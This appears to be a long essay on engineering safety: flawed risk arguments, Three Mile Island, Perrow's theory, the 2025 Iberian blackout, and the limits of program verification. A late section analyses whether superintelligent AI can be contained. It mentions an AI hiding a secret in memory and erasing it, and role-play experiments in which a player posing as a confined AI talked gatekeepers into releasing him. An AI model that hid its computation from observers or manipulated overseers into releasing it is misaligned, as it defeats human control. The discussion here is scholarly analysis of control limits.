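The report supplies only P(X|A), here 10⁻⁹. Suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

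P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own calculation more precise would barely change it.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that the collider might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. The study put the risk below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error,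 the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

When a report puts a risk at nearly zero, the true figure can't be much lower, so any noticeable correction for error must raise the estimate. This is so even though errors can go either way, as they did at the Castle tests, where a later bomb, Koon, gave about a tenth of its predicted yield.

The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If that too were one in a billion, the total risk would stay at one in a billion however shaky the argument. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, as the collider shows. After it had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected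 bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea how likely a particle physics disaster would be if the argument for safety were flawed, and they try to show how low that probability would have to be. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think it would be bold to assume so low a figure without further argument. A physicist could fairly answer that 0.15% is already a high probability for the end of the world by a mechanism nobody has ever observed.

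For familiar technologies, experience can supply P(X|not A). An engineer who doubts the calculations for a new road bridge can check how often similar bridges have collapsed. The first machine of its kind has no such record, so people who disagree about P(X|not A) have little evidence to settle the question. The formula is still useful because it limits what a very small calculated number can prove. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that one physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure by itself. Downer has a related doubt about airliners. He thinks their reliability calculations cannot work in principle, although they do in practice.

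A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the worked example falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Physicists did something similar for the LHC, arguing that tiny black holes would evaporate and that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge. They also argued that if stable, neutral black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In practice, such arguments are seldom fully independent, because the people who make them have learned the same physics.

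### Margins and simpler designs

Engineers protect their designs against omissions they haven't identified. The most familiar protection is a safety factor, the ratio between the load that would break a part and the greatest load its designers expect. Lift ropes commonly have a factor of around ten, but aircraft structures usually have 1.5 because extra weight increases fuel use on every flight.

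In *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008), the Swedish philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson argue that safety factors protect against uncertainty as well as calculable risk. Engineers can often assign probabilities to heavier loads and weaker materials than expected. It is much harder to assign them to an imperfect theory, an unknown way of failing or a blunder in the design, but a thicker beam gives some protection against all of these.

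Margins can also disappear without anyone noticing. *Thin Skinned* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that after a Boeing 757 lost cabin pressure, investigators found that the skin in the damaged area was up to a tenth thinner than Boeing had specified. And a margin helps only if the failure involves the quantity that the engineers enlarged. The 737 had generous allowances for crack length and number of flights, but neither covered small cracks that joined up, just as stronger refrigerator pipes would not have protected the ozone layer.

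Inherently safe design goes further by removing the source of danger. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed this up as "what you don't have, can't leak". A plant that stores less of a poisonous chemical is safer whether a leak comes from corrosion, sabotage or something nobody has thought of. In 1972 Boeing similarly stopped relying on glue to carry the load in the 737's joints. It made the joints thick enough for the rivets to carry the load, so nobody had to predict how the glue would age.

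This protection also has drawbacks. Thicker joints add weight, and a plant with small stocks needs more frequent deliveries, which carry their own risks. Boeing introduced the thicker joint only after it had built 291 737s with the old one, including Aloha's, which was the 152nd. Removing one hazard may also introduce another. Freon was an inherently safe replacement for ammonia by the standards of 1930, but it damages the ozone layer.

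### When failure repairs the model

Aviation has a good answer to most of these worries because each accident corrects the model. After Aloha, the FAA required manufacturers to show by full-scale tests that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within an aircraft's design life. It also made corrosion control compulsory and, in 2002, ordered airlines to replace parts of the old joints. Downer treats this as a distinguishing feature of epistemic accidents, because every aircraft of a type contains the same mistaken assumption. The accident is likely to recur until someone understands it, and the lesson then protects the whole fleet.

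Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no other incident like Aloha's. A year later, a joint in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 cracked along its rivets over Arizona and left a hole about five feet long. Investigators blamed faulty installation of a panel at the factory. This time the skin did flap open, and everyone survived. The designers' revised model had not prevented the same kind of cracking, but the damage was far smaller than Aloha's.

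Engineers can learn from a failure only if the evidence survives. The Comet that crashed in January 1954 fell into the Mediterranean, and flights resumed in March after engineers had modified the fleet to address the causes they could think of. In April a second Comet broke up, killing all 21 people on board. Aloha's pilots landed most of their aircraft, but the section where the tear began was lost at sea, so investigators had to infer its condition from the rest.

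People must also draw the right lesson from a failure. Corrosion had already broken up a 737 over Taiwan in 1981, seven years before Aloha. After Bravo, physicists quickly improved their figures for lithium. This was worth doing, but if Bates and Chadwick are right, it did not correct the error that had misled the designers. Lessons also carry over only if the next machine resembles the last one. Aircraft manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composites partly because much of what they had learned from decades of accidents applied only to aluminium.

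Above all, society has to be able to recover from the first failure. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people, and the industry can study the wreckage. If a failure killed millions, or if nobody could reverse it, the lesson would come too late for most of the people who needed it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. It argues that people should take even small probabilities of such failures seriously. It adds that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so the lack of firm figures is no reason to ignore a warning.

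Applied without limit, this principle would forbid almost everything, since anyone can imagine dropping a pencil leading to catastrophe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. This is a sensible test for ruling out idle fears, but Freon would have passed it in 1930, when no one knew of a mechanism by which it could cause a catastrophe.

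People can sometimes learn from small failures what would be too dangerous to learn from a large one. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a model of a rare disaster also predicts smaller, more common accidents, people should check whether those accidents happen as often as predicted. Aloha's staff had already found a 7.5-inch crack on another aircraft, which was a chance to make that check.

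## Failures that arise from the interaction of parts

Engineers can understand every part of a machine and still be surprised by what the parts do together. The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on this observation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which he had studied for the presidential commission investigating it.

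### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so they need a constant supply of water. Workers had been clearing a blockage in the water-purifying equipment, and water had probably got into the air lines that operated its valves. Backup pumps started at once, but someone had left the valves on their pipes shut, apparently after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown they were closed.

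The reactor's own cooling water grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, although the fuel still gave off heat from radioactive decay. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent the electrical command to close.

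Emergency pumps then began to force water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank with the relief valve at its top. This normally worked, but with the valve open, water in the reactor boiled and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The gauge read high while the reactor was losing its coolant. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before someone from the next shift closed a second valve behind the stuck one. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear harm to the health of people nearby.

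None of the faults was unusual on its own. The commission concluded that the closed backup valves, which an operator opened after eight minutes, had little effect on the outcome except to distract people. The damage came from the combination of a stuck valve, a misleading light, a gauge that accurately measured the wrong tank, and a sensible rule applied in the one situation where it was dangerous.

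### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned or expected and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. By contrast, in a linear system, such as an assembly line, a broken station holds up the next one and anyone can see why. A system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot wait, their order is fixed, and operators have few substitutes when something is missing. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, a cancelled lecture can move to next week.

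He placed familiar systems on a grid of the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices | Mines, research firms, universities |

In a complex system, small faults are likely to combine in ways that confuse the operators, and tight coupling means that the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. Perrow thought that some accidents of this kind are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

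Part of his reason was the number of combinations. A plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million sets of three. In most of these combinations the components can't affect each other, and engineers use walls, distance and separate power supplies to keep it that way, but no team can study all the remaining combinations.

Perrow also saw a conflict in how to run such plants. Complex systems need operators on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tightly coupled systems need operators to follow preset procedures immediately, because there is no time for discussion. He argued that an organisation that has to do both will do one of them badly. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He was willing to keep and improve chemical plants and aircraft, partly because their accidents do less damage and partly because the alternatives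 would cost more.

### Safeguards that add ways to fail

Adding a safety device, the obvious response to an accident, also adds a part that can interact with the others. The reactor at Three Mile Island lost coolant through a valve installed to protect it. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in October 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The piece came from a lining that the builders had added late in construction to help spread out the fuel if it ever melted.

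Backups can also change how people behave. Someone who knows that two colleagues will check a form may read it less carefully, and a manager with a better warning system may decide to run the plant faster.

A safeguard that adds some risk is still worth having if it removes more. The containment building at Three Mile Island is the reason the accident damaged the plant owner's finances far more than the health of people living nearby. Perrow's examples show that engineers have to estimate both the risk a safeguard removes and the risk it adds, and that the added risk is usually harder to see.

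### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to be doing what Perrow thought impossible. They spent long periods aboard American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers, and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations.

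On a carrier, crews launch and recover aircraft within seconds of each other on a crowded deck slick with oil, and many of the sailors are about 20 years old. Researchers saw constant training and much deliberate overlap, with several people listening to the same radio channels and repeating back critical settings. Anyone on deck, of any rank, could stop a landing. In one often-repeated story, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found it, and the next day they commended him in front of the crew.

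The most direct answer to Perrow was about authority. In quiet periods, carrier crews followed the ordinary chain of command. When the pace rose, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, until the rush ended and the hierarchy returned. If that is right, an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

The weakness of the research is that the team picked organisations with excellent records and did not compare them with a matching group with poor records. Some of the bad ones may also train constantly and reward honesty. La Porte and his colleagues were cautious about this and did not claim to have found a recipe. Carriers and control towers also have more slack than they seem to. A pilot who misses the deck can go round again or divert, and a controller can hold aircraft far apart. Operators of a reactor that is losing coolant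 have little equivalent to either option.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. He chose the subject because it looked favourable to the optimists. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident.

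The archives contained many more close calls than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, on the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had started. By then staff at Duluth had discovered the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway at Volk Field, flashing his lights to stop the planes.

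In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber over Thule so that, if the station lost contact, the crew could tell commanders whether it had been attacked or had only lost communications. If one of the bombs had gone off, Scott Sagan argued, the explosion would have looked very much like the attack that the flight was meant to rule out.

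Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He also found that the military learned less from its close calls than the optimists would expect, because secrecy kept reports from spreading and officers had careers to protect. La Porte and Rochlin answered that the two theories were not really rivals, since one explains why hazardous systems are prone to fail and the other explains how some people keep them from failing.

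The incidents support either side, depending on what one thinks stopped them from escalating. A car on a runway may have been the kind of quick improvisation that the Berkeley group admired, or it may have been luck. Sagan showed that dangerous combinations arose repeatedly in an organisation that was trying hard to prevent them, but he could not show how likely the last safeguard was to fail.

### Safety as a problem of control

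Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and earlier work, she argues that a system made entirely of reliable parts can still cause a disaster.

One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the sensors in its legs when they unfolded, well above the ground. The software stored the signal, treated it as proof of landing once the craft was about 40 metres up, and shut off the engines. No part had broken. Engineers knew that the sensors gave such signals, and the software followed its written requirements. Perrow's theory explains how several failures combine, so it does little to explain this loss. A system can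 also be unreliable but safe, such as a lift whose brakes lock at the slightest fault.

Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. Operators, managers and regulators each have to keep the level below them within safe limits, so they need an accurate understanding of its condition and feedback as it changes. At Three Mile Island, the operators wrongly believed that the valve was closed and the reactor was full of water. On this view, the number of faults matters less than the lack of a gauge for the reactor's water level and of a light showing the valve's actual position, both of which a designer could have supplied.

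Engineers using Nancy Leveson's method of analysis examine each control action and ask how it could cause harm if nobody takes it when it is needed, if someone takes it when it is dangerous, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. They can do this before anything has gone wrong, which is a clear advantage over placing a plant on Perrow's grid. But they still have to think of the circumstances in which each failure could happen. A team that has never thought of water rising in one tank while another empties may list "operators reduce emergency cooling" and see no circumstance in which they would do so.

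### Whether the theory could be wrong

After almost any accident, an investigator can find several faults that interacted and call the accident normal in Perrow's sense. If a complex plant runs safely for 40 years, a defender of his theory can say that its accident has not happened yet. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling, and that few accidents fit his description.

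Perrow did exclude some disasters from his theory. He blamed the chemical leak at Bhopal in 1984 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 mainly on managers and officials who had not tried very hard to be safe. These exclusions make his theory less empty than its critics suggest, but also less important, because it doesn't cover some of the worst industrial disasters of the century. Leveson's account has a similar difficulty, because if every accident is by definition a failure of control, no accident could count against it.

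A few researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling. Frederick Wolf rated the complexity of American oil refineries and reported in 2001 that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous chemicals. In 2007 he and Patricia Sampson published further evidence that complexity and coupling together matter as Perrow predicted. This is useful support, although a complex refinery also has more pipes and valves that can leak for ordinary reasons, which is hard to correct for completely. Most of these releases are also small, whereas Perrow was concerned with catastrophes.

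Aviation is counterevidence. Airliners are in the dangerous corner of the grid and have become far more complex since 1984, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen a great deal. This decline is consistent with a theory that predicts only that accidents will sometimes happen, but such a theory is another form of the weak reading.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, most of which concerned voltage, rather than to a single root cause.

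Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that supplies reactive power raises it. A long transmission line supplies reactive power when it carries little current.

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This worked but raised the voltage, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the findings in the trade magazine POWER. Voltage had at times been low during the swings, so operators had also switched off some of the shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. They had to switch these back on by hand, and they ran out of time.

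Just after 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they delivered, whatever the voltage was doing. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work through the figures for a plant with a power factor of 0.98, where the power factor is the share of the total (apparent) power that does useful work:

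reactive power = tan(arccos 0.98) × power delivered ≈ 0.2 × power delivered

So the 500-megawatt drop reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars when the grid needed more absorption.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. The main line there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within its normal range. But protective relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where control room operators may not see it. Nineteen seconds later plants near Badajoz disconnected, and others in five provinces followed within two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants. By 12:33:24 Spain had lost its last power link to France.

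Several safeguards made matters worse or were no help. The relays that disconnected plants to protect their equipment together brought down the grid. When Albustami and Taha simulated the worst cascades on three test grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected, but with the relays removed, only 3, 1 and 1 reached the voltage that would have triggered them. (Removing the relays from a real grid would risk wrecking the equipment.) Spain and Portugal also had automatic schemes designed to cut off customers when generation fell short. These worked as designed, but disconnecting customers from a grid with too much voltage tends to raise the voltage further.

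### What people had foreseen, and what they changed

ENTSO-E's panel described the 2025 Iberian blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage. Measures to calm power swings used up the margin for handling a voltage problem ten minutes later, and this exact sequence would have been very hard to predict. Investigators could not fully reconstruct it even afterwards. The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported that, because of missing data, they could not establish what set off most of the wind and solar disconnections.

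The problems that combined in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 were visible beforehand. In January, the Spanish regulator, CNMC, noted that voltages had come close to the permitted maximum and sometimes exceeded it, and it expected this to get worse. Brussels Signal's *Spain ignored numerous warnings about blackouts due to renewables* (2025) quotes the passage, though its headline blames renewable energy more than the investigators later did. In February, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, listed the lack of real-time information from small solar installations among its risks, according to MLex's *High renewables shares a transition risk for power grid, Spanish operator says* (2025). Recordings obtained for Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) show that technicians had been discussing irregularities by telephone since January. *The prologue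 of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, describes uncontrolled voltage swings during the week before the blackout.

Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute course of events was a surprise, but the mechanism was a visible threat that people had neglected. That seems right, and it counts against the strongest version of Perrow's claim. In their simulations, three cascades caused 11, 4 and 17 disconnections when plants absorbed a fixed proportion, but only 2, 0 and 1 when plants adjusted to the voltage. The technology to do this was already available. Perrow had also classified power grids as linear systems. Either he misclassified them or decades of new equipment have made them less linear, and his theory includes no measurement that would settle which.

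The parties still disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that the operator's planning always assumed that every power station met its legal obligations, and that some had not. The large electricity companies reply that the operator had scheduled the year's lowest level of conventional generation despite repeated alerts (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)). The panel, which had no mandate to assign liability, found that several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time and paid no penalty for missing it. Red Eléctrica did not monitor those shortfalls in real time, so in Leveson's terms it was relying on an assumption to control the voltage when it needed feedback.

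Spain has since adopted dozens of new measures on voltage control, according to Vélez (2026) in *Gobierno, CNMC y Red Eléctrica suman decenas de medidas*, who takes them as a sign that the law had a gap. By the end of October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 gigawatts of renewable plants to help control voltage, a little under half of the capacity that could do so (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). These plants respond to conditions that they also help to create, so engineers have to tune them to avoid setting off new swings.

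In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has increased the grid's safety margin by using more gas-fired power stations than would run under market conditions alone. This had cost €783 million by August 2026, according to El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón* (2026). Even with these extra stations running, in October 2025 the operator reported two weeks of abrupt voltage changes and warned of a possible second blackout (Euronews' *In the dark*, 2025).

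Restoring Spain's power took up to 16 hours in some regions. Engineers must restart a dead grid in stages, beginning with power stations that can start without outside electricity. The regulator, CNMC, judged the recovery quick and effective, but found that some of the stations in the restart plan were unavailable when the operators needed them and that nobody had ever tested the whole procedure (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

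## What can be proved about a system's behaviour

Spain's engineers could not prove in advance that their restart plan would work, partly because nobody has a complete description of a national power grid. A computer program's text, however, determines exactly what each step does, so people can in principle prove mathematically how the program will behave. If people can show that any complex artefact is free of waywardness, it is probably a program.

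### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Mathematicians found a limit to what can be proved about a program's behaviour before anyone had built a modern computer. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing studied what is now called the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day. Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case. The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently.

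Suppose a program, H, could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use H to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite of what H predicts. When D receives its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

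In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Safety is one example, because a program that runs a harmless program P and then deletes the user's files does damage only if P stops, so a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why There is no General Solution to the Problem of Software Verification*, give another proof that no method of checking software can be fully general.

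These results still allow proofs about particular programs, and Turing produced one of the first in the late 1940s. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits him and John von Neumann with each showing how to prove a small program correct. Engineers can also restrict the programming language so that the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before it starts. Every program in that language stops, but programmers can no longer write everything they might want.

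A checker can also return "don't know". The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core only after a checker has established that they are safe. The checker rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. In 2003 a tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, would never make certain errors, such as dividing by zero.

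Turing's and Rice's theorems also concern idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it runs without new input it must eventually stop or repeat itself, which makes its halting problem solvable in principle. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to run through in practice. The main obstacle for real machines is therefore size, which engineers can reduce by writing smaller and simpler programs.

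### Whether a superintelligence could be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this mathematics to advanced AI. They imagine a function, Harm, that takes a program and the state of the world and decides whether running the program would hurt people. A second function, Control, blocks the program if it would and otherwise lets it run. They then construct a program, much like the file-deleting one, that runs an arbitrary program in isolation and harms humans after that program finishes. A perfect version of Harm would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist, and without it Control can't work either.

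This much is sound, but it concerns arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, disputes this assumption. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out, usually for a reason. Designers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER also points out that particular theorems, such as Pythagoras', can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

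The proof also depends on defining Control as a procedure that must let every harmless program run. Without that requirement, the impossibility result no longer holds. A guard that blocks any program it cannot prove harmless will never let a harmful one through, provided its reasoning is sound. At worst, it blocks everything and is useless. The theorem does not establish how much useful work such a guard would permit, which is an engineering question. The proof also assumes that the guard must decide before a program runs, whereas people control many machines by watching them and intervening.

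Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could bring the error rate as close to zero as anyone likes, though never to zero. They note that people use their phones even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch. Their doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from computability theory.

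Busy beavers show how hard it can be to prove whether even a tiny program will stop. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states. In 2021 the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states. About 40 five-state machines remained unresolved because people believed they would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, many of whose members were amateurs, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The winner was the record holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. But the collaborators soon found a six-state machine for which the question of whether it stops depends on a problem similar to a famous unsolved one in number theory. Proofs about particular programs can therefore get further than pessimists expect, but the best available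 methods can fail even on very small programs.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, while containment may also depend on how it computes. For example, a machine might write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before giving a harmless answer. In that case, Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. The objection probably weakens the file-deleting construction less, since that construction doesn't need Rice's theorem. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, and cites role-playing experiments in which a man playing a confined AI persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three out of five attempts. Those experiments are evidence about human gullibility, which may matter more in practice, but they have little bearing on decidability.

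### Yampolskiy on prediction and control

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions as the system and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any human.

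The proof does not justify its inference that anyone who can predict a program's decisions must be as intelligent as the program. Given centuries, someone with a pencil and the program's text could work out its next decision by following the instructions, without any special talent. The argument also needs the premise that the prediction must arrive in time to be useful. With that premise, it is plausible and close to Wiener's worry about machines that work faster than people can think.

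Even so, a system can be safe even if its actions are unpredictable. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its next move, but they knew it would try to win. A programmer can prove that all of a chess program's moves will be legal without predicting what they will be. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. He concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe.

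In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) claims that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He grants that programmers can verify and completely control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. But he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people will eventually face it. He adds that partial safety does not count as safety when human extinction is possible.

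The argument depends mostly on these extra premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break podcast interviews about AI into separate premises, and had human coders check a sample. Their breakdown of Yampolskiy's case includes a forecast that AI systems will keep modifying themselves, a claim that humanity would get no second chance, and a comparison of permanent safety to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. That standard is too strict, since software can contain thousands of bugs that could never kill anyone.

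Yampolskiy's point about second chances is stronger, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year comes to almost 10% over a century, while a one-in-a-million chance comes to about 0.01%. To show that people cannot control advanced AI well enough, he would need evidence that engineers cannot get the yearly risk low enough, not just a proof that they cannot get it to zero.

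One reply to all these arguments is to build only systems that people can verify, much as Linux admits only programs that its checker can clear. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this option because they think verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that machines able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within such limits. They may be right, but this is a claim about usefulness that evidence could overturn. Another problem with the reply is that a company that builds only verifiable systems may lose business to one that does not. The reply also assumes that a verified system will behave as its proof leads people to expect.

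### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a specification in mathematical language and prove that the code meets it, while a computer checks each step of the proof. They must also state their assumptions about the network, the disks and everything else the code relies on. The conclusion holds only if the trusted computing base is correct, which includes the specification, the software that checks the proof, the operating system and the hardware. The work is slow. A team in Australia that verified seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, in 2009 spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof and its tools.

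In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well such guarantees hold in practice. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing, and they are notoriously hard to get right. The researchers chose IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, wrote tests, and built a tool that simulated bad conditions by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and producing spurious errors.

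They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and nine of those could make servers crash or hang. In one, Verdi destroyed its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. In another, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof was correct but did not cover memory use.

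Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers disabled this guarantee by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not regard it as a bug. The other three bugs were in the verification tools. If a component called the prover crashed, one of these bugs made the tools report success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

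In more than eight months of work, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features and users. Still, the three teams had tried hardest to prove the protocols correct, so the lack of bugs there is good evidence that the proofs worked. An earlier study of 11 compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had a similar result. It found more than 325 bugs, and the 11 in CompCert, a partly verified compiler, were all outside the parts with proofs.

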